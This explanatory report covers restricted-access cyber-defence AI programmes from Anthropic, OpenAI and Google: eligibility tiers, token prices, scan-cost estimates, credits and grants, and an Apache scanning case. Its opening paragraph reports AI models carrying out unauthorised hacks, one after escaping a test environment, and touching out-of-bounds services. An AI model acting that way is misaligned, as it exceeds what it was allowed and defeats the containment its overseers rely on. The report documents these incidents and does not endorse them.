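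A model that rarely refuses has to stay within the limits its user sets. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that OpenAI's 5.6 models carried out unauthorised hacks over the summer, in one case after escaping a test environment. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in that case. In a later test, without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-bounds service alone 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor.

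### Who qualifies for Daybreak now?

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. When OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers in August, it described both as open to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November it accepted Red applications only from organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals. Every Red customer can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to either tier.

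Blue's effect depends on the model. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 models, it does so only if the organisation also has Red approval. Reduced refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, require Red itself. A customer with only Blue must choose between the newest models with ordinary safeguards and older ones with fewer refusals. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails.

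Individuals need a paid plan and at least one physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Organisations go through a separate process, and those with GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from approved network addresses.

OpenAI handles data retention separately from approval, so joining Daybreak does not entitle a customer to have its data deleted. In April the company warned that it might limit permissive models where it could not see how people used them. Customers can now run GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary retention if they set up a safeguard called Private Safety Processing. Blue and Red customers may not use their access to serve outside clients. OpenAI has a partner programme for that.

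### Google and Microsoft

Google entered later with a narrower offer. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches. On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, infrastructure operators and the makers of widely used technology. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with public models.

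Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits simulated attacks, malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out how software operates from the finished product) for defence or academic research. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Only internal security teams may use the restricted model. They must use phishing-resistant logins, and the organisation must track which employees use the model. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team.

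Microsoft's Foundry cloud service offers all three of Anthropic's tiers. A customer deploys a Claude model there, links its subscription and applies through Anthropic's portal, so Anthropic still decides who gets access.

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it opens up | Important limits | Login and security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
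| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Most attack work stays blocked | Phishing-resistant login and no long-lived API keys from 15 December |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks, exploit building | 75 users; no ransomware or physical damage | Phishing-resistant login, controlled devices, background checks |
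| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | 25 users; in-depth review | Red Team conditions, single company-wide login, malware protection |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Incident response, malware analysis, patch checking | Newest models keep ordinary safeguards | Physical security key for individuals; separate process for organisations |
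| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit testing, advanced vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Google Fairwind | Governments and selected organisations | Finding and patching flaws, simulated attacks | Internal security teams only | Phishing-resistant login, tracking of employee use |

### A water utility with two security staff

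A hypothetical utility supplies water to a mid-sized city. Two people handle its security, and it buys almost all of its control software from vendors.

The utility should qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access, which admits municipal utilities and could be approved within days. The condition that takes effect on 15 December is the most likely obstacle. Buying security keys for the two security staff is easy, but access on Anthropic's Team plan applies to every user, so the utility would have to buy keys for all of them or set up a separate account for its security staff. If it runs automated scans with an API key, it would also have to replace the key with short-lived credentials, which the two staff may not have done before.

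The utility probably would not qualify for Red Team Access, because it has no red team. Anthropic accepts a sector security obligation as proof of an operator's security programme, so the utility would not need an expensive certificate. But it would still have to name a testing team and show that the team has the skills. If it hires outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply instead.

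OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, and it suits the utility's needs well. The main uncertainty is how OpenAI would use its discretion. It considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and a single utility can do less of this than a software vendor. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure organisations to request subsidised access but does not guarantee funding or a model. With Blue, the utility could use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but GPT-6.2 Astra would keep its ordinary safeguards. Red would be hard to justify for a team that does no vulnerability research.

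A utility looks least likely to get access through Fairwind. Google's examples of priority infrastructure are healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance, and an applicant needs to be a Google Cloud customer, which would probably rule out a utility that is not one. CodeMender would also be of limited use to an organisation that writes little code. The cyber clinics Flynn describes might suit such an organisation better. Google's charitable arm funds these clinics, which have given free hands-on support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities.

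For a team this small, the work after approval may be a bigger obstacle than the application. On several of Anthropic's business products, an administrator must assign access to particular people or workspaces before it takes effect, and OpenAI's Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it. Somebody then has to check the model's findings and ask the vendor for a patch. The utility could instead hire a security firm that Anthropic has approved to provide a managed service. The firm would meet the login rules, operate the model and give the two employees a finished report.

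## What does restricted access cost?

Approved organisations pay for restricted models by the token, and the list prices fell quickly in 2026. By November, the newest Mythos model cost 68% less per token than Mythos Preview had in April. For a small operator, checking and acting on the model's results may cost more than the tokens.

### List prices since April

In April Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, to apply after a preview period funded largely by free credits. Mythos 5 followed in June at $10 and $50, which is 60% less. Anthropic told users to expect it to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

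Mythos 5.1 kept those rates. Its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, did too, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic was cutting the charge for rereading cached text by 75%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the November model, and twice that for a faster mode, which might suit a team responding to an attack in progress.

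Anthropic's Opus models are cheaper than its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card effective 31 August, lists every version from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 at $5 and $25. By October, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5.

The more expensive model has not always been the better one. On CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus also did slightly better at rediscovering known flaws, with 81.3% against 78.3%. The gaps are small, but these results gave a defender approved for both models no reason to pay two and a half times as much for Mythos in October. Mythos 5.2 then took the lead on both tests, with 76.3% and 89.6%.

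OpenAI charges extra for a restricted model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists the model at $12.50 for input and $75 for output. In October, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the general model GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, a promotional rate due to last until at least 21 November. The Cyber model cost about three times as much as Sol for input and almost four times as much for output. It cost 25% more for input and 50% more for output than GPT-6 Astra, a newer general model without a promotion.

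| Model | Who could use it | Date of price (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | April | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | June | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Any customer | June | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Verified organisations | August | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Any customer | October | $4 | $20 |
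| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved defenders | October | $12.50 | $75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Any customer | October | $4 (promotional) | $20 (promotional) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Any customer | October | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Verified organisations | November | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer | November | $8 | $40 |

### What could a higher price do?

Before June, an organisation needed an invitation to use Anthropic's most expensive model and, once its credits ran out, the money to pay for it. Since then, each Mythos model has had a public counterpart at the same price, so verification is what limits access to the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same specifications and pricing for both 5.1 models.

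A premium could still help a developer with scarce computing capacity by discouraging customers from using the restricted model for work that a cheaper one could do. It could also pay for reviewing applications, monitoring users and training a separate model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI has not said which of these costs, if any, its premium covers.

Developers can also ration capacity directly. OpenAI limits how many tokens a customer may send to GPT-5.6-Cyber each minute, from 500,000 in the lowest paid band to 40 million in the highest. A job of 420 million tokens would take at least 14 hours at the lower limit and about 11 minutes at the higher. Customers move to higher bands automatically as they use and spend more, so a small newcomer waits longer for the same job than an established technology company, even if both have approval.

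Price is a poor way to keep attackers out. For a criminal who expects to make $1 million from a successful break-in, a $12,500 search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 1.25 percentage points. Even at ten times that price, the search would be worthwhile if it raised the chance by more than 12.5 points. A small utility would probably have given up well before that price. A criminal using a stolen account would pay nothing, because the bill would go to the account's owner.

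A high price also discourages work that benefits other people. An organisation that searches a widely used open-source library for flaws pays for the search, while the library's other users get the repair for free. It may reasonably decide that the search isn't worth the money, even if the benefit to all users together would easily justify the price.

### A scan of 400 million tokens

A hypothetical scan uses 400 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. Anthropic estimates that a token is about four characters of English text. If the same holds for code and an average line has 40 characters, a program with a million lines contains about 10 million tokens. The scan could then read the whole program 40 times, or its riskiest parts many more times.

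Without discounts, the scan would have cost $12,500 with Mythos Preview ($10,000 for input and $2,500 for output). It would have cost $5,000 with Mythos 5 in June and would cost $4,000 with Mythos 5.2.

The search of OpenBSD, which cost Anthropic less than $20,000, is a real case of similar size. If Anthropic calculated that figure at Mythos Preview's undiscounted list price, with the same mix of input and output, $20,000 would have bought 640 million input tokens and 32 million output tokens. The hypothetical scan is a little under two-thirds as large. Repeating the OpenBSD search with the same number of tokens would cost about $6,400 at November prices.

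The search produced several dozen findings. If there were 40, each cost up to $500 in tokens on average, though some were more important than others. A buyer has to budget for the whole search, including the runs that find nothing. Searching a different program for the same money might turn up nothing serious.

Most customers should pay less than the undiscounted figures because of caching. The next table also gives the cost if the model stores 40 million of the input tokens in a short-term cache and reads the other 360 million from it. The figure for Mythos Preview assumes Anthropic's standard cache rates, and the one for Mythos 5.2 assumes the rates for its public twin. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

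| Model and date of price (2026) | Scan without discounts | Scan with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | $12,500 | $4,650 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | $5,000 | $1,860 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, August | $5,000 | $1,590 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | $4,000 | $1,272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | $2,000 | $672 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, October | $6,500 | $2,575 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, October (promotional) | $2,000 | $744 |

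Caching raises output's share of the Mythos 5.2 bill from 20% to 63%. A team that has already set up caching will therefore save more by asking for shorter reports than by giving the model less code to read. CloudZero, which helps businesses track their cloud spending, checked the rates on 10 November and found that cached text still cost 2.5% of the ordinary input price, the same proportion as for Fable 5.1.

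Anthropic also halves its token prices for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. In August it offered this for Mythos 5.1 through its own service and Google's cloud, but not through Amazon's or Microsoft's. Batch processing suits independent requests, such as rating thousands of files by how likely they are to contain a flaw. It is less useful for a long investigation in which each step depends on the previous result.

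Some customers will pay more than the table shows. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep all processing in the United States, which would add $400 to the undiscounted Mythos 5.2 scan. OpenAI adds the same percentage on newer models for regional processing, and for service that meets FedRAMP, the American government's security standard for cloud products. The August rate card lists Opus 5 in Amazon's separate government cloud at 20% above the usual price, but lists no Mythos model there.

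Large programs can also cost more to scan at OpenAI. For requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the usual rate for input and one and a half times the usual rate for output on both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request in the scan were that long, the undiscounted cost with Sol would rise from $2,000 to $3,800, close to the cost with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic charges the same rate for requests of any length, up to the model's limit of a million tokens.

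Mythos 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Mythos 5.1, but a customer that uses 25% more tokens on the same job saves nothing. The Information titled an article *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* because of the cost to users. Large customers can ask Anthropic for a volume discount, but a utility that runs one scan a year will probably pay the list price.

### Costs outside the token bill

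Someone has to read the findings, reproduce the serious ones, and decide what to do. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the hypothetical scan produces 40 findings, each takes five hours to check and report, and skilled work costs $80 an hour, the checking costs $16,000. The undiscounted token bill at November prices adds $4,000, for a total of $20,000, compared with $28,500 at April's token price. Anthropic's 68% price cut would have reduced the total by only 30%, and making the model free would save another $4,000.

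A utility may find it harder to spare the 200 hours than the money. At the water utility with two security staff, the checking would take one of them five weeks of full-time work, leaving the other to handle everything else. An outside specialist could do the checking, but would probably charge more than $80 an hour.

An organisation also has to provide a safe environment for the model's tests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* says OpenAI recommends isolating this work from sensitive production systems and monitoring what the model does. The organisation must also decide which actions need a person's approval, and arrange more supervision as it lets the model do more.

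For ordinary software, the test environment can be cheap. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour to run a hosted agent, plus tokens, so a thousand hours costs $80 before tokens. OpenAI rents isolated computing environments for $0.03 to $1.92 per 20 minutes, depending on memory, so a thousand hours of the most expensive one would cost $5,760.

Industrial equipment is harder to test because a hosted environment will not contain a copy of a pumping station. The operator may need spare controllers, a software licence from the vendor, and an engineer who knows how the real system behaves. An operator that cannot afford these might restrict the model to reading code and configuration files, which is safer than experimenting on live equipment but leaves more doubt about whether a reported flaw is real.

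If a repair needs a planned outage, the operator may have to pay for overtime and a backup supply. A lower price for the model does not reduce these costs. It may add to the pressure on maintenance schedules, because the operator can afford to look for more flaws but cannot stop the plant more often to fix them.

Meeting a programme's security conditions also takes time and money. Most of that cost depends little on how much an organisation uses the model, so the cost per use is highest for organisations that use it least. If preparation takes 60 hours at $80 an hour, it adds $4,800 to the cost of a scan for an organisation that runs only one, and $48 per scan for an organisation that runs a hundred.

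A large software company may already have the staff, test systems and login controls, so its extra cost is mostly tokens. A small operator may have to pay for these before it can use the model. Free credits would cover little of that cost, and the operator might get more from a managed service that spreads the fixed costs over many clients.

### Did Anthropic restrict Mythos because it was expensive to run?

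Some people suspected in the spring that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos widely. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI gave investors this explanation for the delay. OpenAI knows what it takes to serve a large model, but it also had an interest in making a competitor look short of capacity.

American officials had a similar concern when Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, they feared that serving the added organisations would make the model less useful to the government, and they also objected on security grounds. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, a White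 House adviser on AI, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply: "Compute is not a constraint".

The dispute concerned 70 more organisations, which would need much less capacity than a public release. Anthropic could have had enough capacity for those organisations but too little for the public, so the spokesperson's answer does not show why the company withheld the model from the public in April. The high price could reflect a capacity shortage, a large profit margin or an attempt to steer customers towards Opus.

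Anthropic's stated reason was safety, and it released Fable 5 in June once it considered its safeguards strong enough. The timing fits that reason, but it would fit equally well if Anthropic had been waiting for a model that cost less to run, since Fable 5's price was less than half of Mythos Preview's. We can't tell from the price how much the running cost fell, because Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller margin.

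Anthropic openly acknowledged that it had to manage its capacity for Fable 5, its public model, in June. It initially included the model in subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for their use separately. It said it would make Fable 5 a standard part of those plans again when it had enough capacity. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day.

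Anthropic's actions after June are better evidence of its motives than the April price. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a request should cost about the same to serve under either name. A shortage of computers would give Anthropic a reason to limit total use of both, but it would not explain why the company sells the model to anyone for ordinary programming while blocking exploit building for customers it hasn't verified. The safety explanation does explain that difference.

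The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's August tiers, though less clearly, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is a separately trained model with its own price. A high running cost could explain the premium, but not why a customer willing to pay still needs approval, or why OpenAI trained the cheaper general model to refuse the same requests. Capacity may well have influenced how many organisations Anthropic admitted in April and May, but only its internal figures could show by how much.

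## What do usage credits and grants buy, and who receives them?

Almost all the support AI developers have given defenders is in tokens, though checking what the model finds may cost a small operator more than the tokens do. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised credits and related services with a face value of about $1.16 billion. The cash grants they made or joined total $15.5 million to $18 million, including money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

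### Who has promised what

The table separates credits from cash. OpenAI's last two commitments also include technical help, and they appear under credits because OpenAI gave only a combined figure for each.

| Date (2026) | Giver | Credits | Cash | Who can receive it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | $10 million | None | Teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure | None announced |
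| 17 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with subsidiaries | None | $12.5 million | Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | None announced |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Up to $100 million | $4 million | Credits: Glasswing participants. Cash: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation | Credits: the Mythos Preview research period |
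| June | Anthropic | Up to $15 million | None | American state, local, tribal and territorial governments; up to $100,000 for each smaller one | New groups through the summer |
| 21 August | Anthropic | $35 million | None | Organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software | None announced |
| Before September | OpenAI | Up to $1 million, including technical help | None | States and utilities affected by attacks on water systems | None announced |
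| 3 September | OpenAI | $1 billion, including training and support | None announced | Defenders with few resources, such as utilities, local governments, community banks and maintainers | Six months (a target) |

The March and April cash figures probably overlap. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the joint grant, Amazon's cloud business put its share at $2.5 million. The donors belong to five corporate groups, so an equal split of the $12.5 million would also be $2.5 million each. In April, Anthropic listed a $2.5 million donation to the same two recipients. If that donation was its share of the joint grant, the cash total is the lower of the two figures above.

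Both totals include a donation that is not in the table. Anthropic is giving $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language. The foundation plans to spend the money on security, including protection against attackers who plant malicious code in shared Python packages.

In June, Anthropic offered credits to governments through a cohort capped at 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Each smaller government could receive up to $100,000. If 100 members each received the full amount, they would use $10 million of the $15 million total, leaving $5 million for later cohorts and for larger bodies such as port authorities. Despite GovTech's headline, StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that the credits pay for publicly available models such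 as Claude Opus 4.8 and that the programme is separate from Project Glasswing, so joining did not give a city access to a restricted model.

OpenAI's February credits went first to specialist security firms. *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) lists Socket and Semgrep, which look for weaknesses in shared software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research vulnerabilities. Maintainers benefit from these credits only if the firms choose to work on their projects.

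Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the whole September commitment as credit for OpenAI's own products. The commitment is a thousand times the size of the offer to water systems, which paid for reviews of code and settings while the systems kept running. Anthropic has not published a budget for its October critical-infrastructure programme. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not specify whether participating companies would get free model use or who would cover the computing costs.

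### What is a credit worth?

A credit's face value is the list price of the model use it pays for. The developer's cost is lower if it normally sells that use at a profit. For example, if a developer spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar of sales (an invented figure), $100 million in credits costs it $40 million. The cost is lower still if the computers would otherwise sit idle. If the developer has to turn away paying customers to serve credit recipients, it gives up the full $100 million in sales.

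The value to the recipient depends on what it would have done without the gift. A bank that had already budgeted $100,000 for the same model saves $100,000. A small town that would never have paid for the model gets something it valued at less than the list price.

Credits also buy more as prices fall. At undiscounted rates, $100,000 would have paid for 8 of the hypothetical 400-million-token scans with Mythos Preview in April, 20 with Mythos 5 in June, and 25 with Mythos 5.2 in November. With caching, it would have paid for 21, 53 and 78, respectively. A local government in Anthropic's June programme could have run about 40 scans at undiscounted rates with Opus 4.8, which cost half as much as Mythos 5.

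Pledges from different months are therefore hard to compare in dollars. A $100 million pledge would have covered 8,000 scans at April's Mythos price and 25,000 at November's. If a developer honours an old pledge in dollars, recipients with unspent credits get more scanning for the same credits. If it treats the pledge as a fixed amount of scanning, it can deliver that amount for much less than the sum it announced.

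Scanning early gives recipients more time to fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. OpenAI's six-month target discourages waiting, but it also encourages organisations to scan before they have arranged for anyone to deal with the results. To meet the target, defenders would have to use about $167 million a month until early March 2027. In September, OpenAI had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in Daybreak. Even if all of them were eligible for subsidies, which the larger companies probably are not, they would need to use an average of $500,000 each by then.

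### How much have defenders used?

The published sums are mostly ceilings or targets, and much less has been published on how much defenders have spent. One measure of use is OpenAI's figure of 20 trillion subsidised tokens for Codex Security, its code-scanning tool. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*, a press report on an initiative that began in June, gives this figure.

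That is enough for about 48,000 scans of the hypothetical size. The tokens' face value depends on their average price, which varies with the model and with caching. At an average of $1 per million tokens, 20 trillion tokens would be worth $20 million, and at $4, $80 million. The 20 trillion figure covers private code as well as open-source code, so it does not show how much of the subsidy reached maintainers.

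Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes grants from the company's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for patching flaws in widely used projects, for automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and for redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and promised to give details of the first recipients within weeks. One use of the fund became public in October. It pays for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free security scanning service for open-source projects, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). At least part of the fund therefore pays for model use that Anthropic itself directs.

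### From a company's donation to a repaired program

Companies that want to support open-source security usually give to a foundation, because they can't easily pay thousands of volunteers individually. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, houses both recipients of the March grant, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Alpha-Omega pays for security work, while OpenSSF brings together companies, individuals and existing security initiatives to work on common tools and standards.

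Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* breaks down the more than $7 million the organization paid out in 2025. About half paid for security engineers at major open-source foundations. Another $1.75 million went to package registries, the sites where programmers download shared components, and $1.25 million paid for more than 60 security audits, or roughly $20,000 each. Most of these categories pay for people's time.

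The money can pass through several organisations. Alpha-Omega funded an audit of vLLM, an open-source program for running AI models, and worked on it with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. The security firm X41 D-Sec did the audit, and the vLLM project received the findings and recommendations. Alpha-Omega also funded an audit of Hex, a package registry with 15 billion downloads, through a foundation that supports the Erlang programming language.

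Other grants pay for a person who stays with a project. Alpha-Omega reported in October that a security initiative at Drupal, a system for building websites, had handled 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months, or about 50 a month, with help from a grant for a resident engineer. Unlike an audit, which gives a project one set of findings, a resident engineer can deal with reports from any source as they arrive.

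Alpha-Omega's plans for the March money are much broader than its past work. It wants at least 10,000 critical projects to apply advanced AI security tools before attackers have wide access to the same capabilities. It also wants at least 100,000 maintainers to know how to use these tools. If the whole $12.5 million went to the 10,000 projects, each would get $1,250, enough for about 16 hours of work at $80 an hour, so Alpha-Omega will have to rely on shared tools and training for most projects.

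Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps run the Linux kernel project, similarly said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grant money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. But he said OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers sort through the reports. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, calls the financial commitments "a genuine start" and wants similar support for other bodies, including the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund.

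### What Apache did with its money and credits

The Apache Software Foundation received both cash and model use from Anthropic. It is responsible for about 350 open-source projects and runs the servers and other services they share.

On 7 April, the Apache Software Foundation (2026) said that Anthropic's $1.5 million would support its infrastructure, security and community. A day later, it announced that it would use the same money, along with $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, to start a Responsible AI Initiative. The initiative will run for at least three years and has a fundraising goal of $10 million (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). It gives projects access to AI models, supports Apache software that AI developers use, and pays for community events, possibly including travel.

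FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) observed that the first announcement of Anthropic's gift didn't mention the Responsible AI initiative, and that the infrastructure grant had quietly become the initiative's seed money. Apache's two descriptions of the gift overlap, since the initiative also supports its security team. But the initiative's hackathons and conference sessions don't directly fix flaws. Because the foundation decides how to spend a cash gift, a donor that wants to pay for repairs has to attach conditions or trust the foundation to agree.

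The initiative's largest reported security project used donated model capacity. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how foundation staff scanned 230 code repositories with Mythos 5 over three days in August. If each scan had been as large as the hypothetical one, the project would have cost $1.15 million at full list price, or about $430,000 with caching. Many of the repositories are probably smaller, but the donated capacity may still have been worth a sizeable fraction of the cash gift.

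Before the scans began, 75 project committees, together responsible for more than 180 repositories, each wrote a threat model, which lists the software's most important parts, the inputs it trusts and the risks it leaves to the operator. Apache's security team then checked every threat model against the code. Scans that used a threat model cost about a fifth less, because the AI model did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions. Maintainers also received fewer findings that they didn't consider flaws.

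Each serious finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Apache told maintainers which problems to deal with first based on how people use the software, so a severe flaw in code that nobody can reach did not come first. Repairs were still under way when Apache published its account. Apache reported few false positives but did not give a rate.

### Would cash do more good?

The main objection to credits is that they pay for finding flaws, which has become the easiest part of the work. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), which Trail of Bits published after a week of scanning open-source projects, concluded that finding flaws was now easier than confirming them, judging their severity, writing acceptable patches and coordinating disclosure. Trail of Bits sells that kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But Anthropic, which sells the tokens, came close to agreeing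 when it launched its Cyber Mission, saying that its partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough. In early November, Anthropic's public record (2026) showed about eight disclosed open-source flaws for every one the company knew had been patched.

The earlier cost illustration assumed that each scan takes $4,000 in tokens and 200 hours ($16,000) of checking. On those invented numbers, $100,000 in cash would pay for five scans and all the checking. The same amount in credits would pay for 25 scans but leave the organisation with 5,000 hours of checking, which would cost $400,000. A defender with no staff would therefore need $4 of labour for every $1 of tokens, whereas Anthropic's April commitment offered up to $25 in credits for every $1 in cash.

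That comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect. Many of the organisations that received its credits were large companies, which already pay people to check findings. The ratio matters more for volunteer projects and small utilities.

If defenders spent OpenAI's entire $1 billion on undiscounted scans with GPT-5.6-Cyber, they could run about 154,000. At 200 hours per scan, the checking would take about 31 million hours, or six months of full-time work for about 31,000 people. The actual requirement should be far smaller, because defenders will use much of the money for other purposes, such as analysing suspicious activity on their networks, and models can do some of the checking. Defenders will still need some human labour that free tokens don't cover.

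Credits may also win customers for the company that gives them, since a team that spends six months building its routines around one developer's models has a reason to keep paying when the credits run out. Cash doesn't tie recipients to a developer's models, but it can still benefit the donor. FOSS Force asked whether Anthropic's gift to Apache was repayment to the open-source world or a way to buy goodwill. Donors can also have a less commercial motive. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that Anthropic and Google rely heavily on open-source code, so they benefit when it becomes safer.

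Recipients can limit their dependence on one supplier. Apache built a separate auditing system that lets staff swap sets of models without changing the rest. One arrangement uses only Anthropic's models, while another combines Mythos with open-weight models that Apache runs itself. A foundation with its own engineers can do this more easily than a utility with two security staff.

Supporters of credits can reply that developers rarely choose between equal amounts of credits and cash. At the hypothetical margin above, $100,000 in credits costs the developer the same as $40,000 in cash. The cash would pay for two scans with full checking, while the credits would cover 25 scans without checking. An organisation with staff available to check the results would therefore do better with the credits, and one without would do better with the cash.

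A second reply is that models can do some of the work after a security problem is found. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents access to Mythos Preview as help for maintainers who already face too many security problems. Apache's draft patches support this, since maintainers could start from a proposed fix. A person still has to decide whether the patch is correct and breaks nothing else.

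Models can also help sort reports, with varying success. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools were good at spotting duplicates. Weeding out false reports and correcting severity ratings were harder, because models tended to rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. Written guidance from the project helped a lot, as it did at Apache. Existing security documentation for pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python encryption library, greatly reduced the number of false findings.

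Grants can also pay directly for the missing labour, as Alpha-Omega's do. The Defender Advantage Fund tries to address the same shortage by giving credits to organisations that patch flaws for maintainers. TNW (2026) linked the fund to its own earlier reporting that patching could not keep pace with Glasswing's discoveries. Because the fund's grants are credits, recipients still need other money for salaries. This may be manageable for a security company or foundation with paid engineers, who can use the free tokens to complete more repairs.

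### OSS Scanner: reports without human review

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October because human review had become a bottleneck. Over six months, its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in widely used software, and people had reviewed and confirmed about 6,000. Some maintainers asked for all the reports without waiting for review, and Anthropic sent them about 5,000. OSS Scanner makes this a regular service for projects that opt in.

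Maintainers apply by submitting a configuration file and a test environment with no internet connection. They can describe which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity, and what kinds of patches they want. Anthropic scans the code with its strongest models, including Mythos, and emails the maintainers reports. Each report describes a suspected flaw, explains how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed fix if the model produced one. Later scans look for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed. The maintainers never operate the model themselves, so this is a form of product-mediated access.

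OSS Scanner is modelled on OSS-Fuzz, which Google has run since 2016. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. Both services favour projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. Maintainers had submitted 116 applications to OSS Scanner by the time of the announcement, according to a Hacker News report that Infobae cites.

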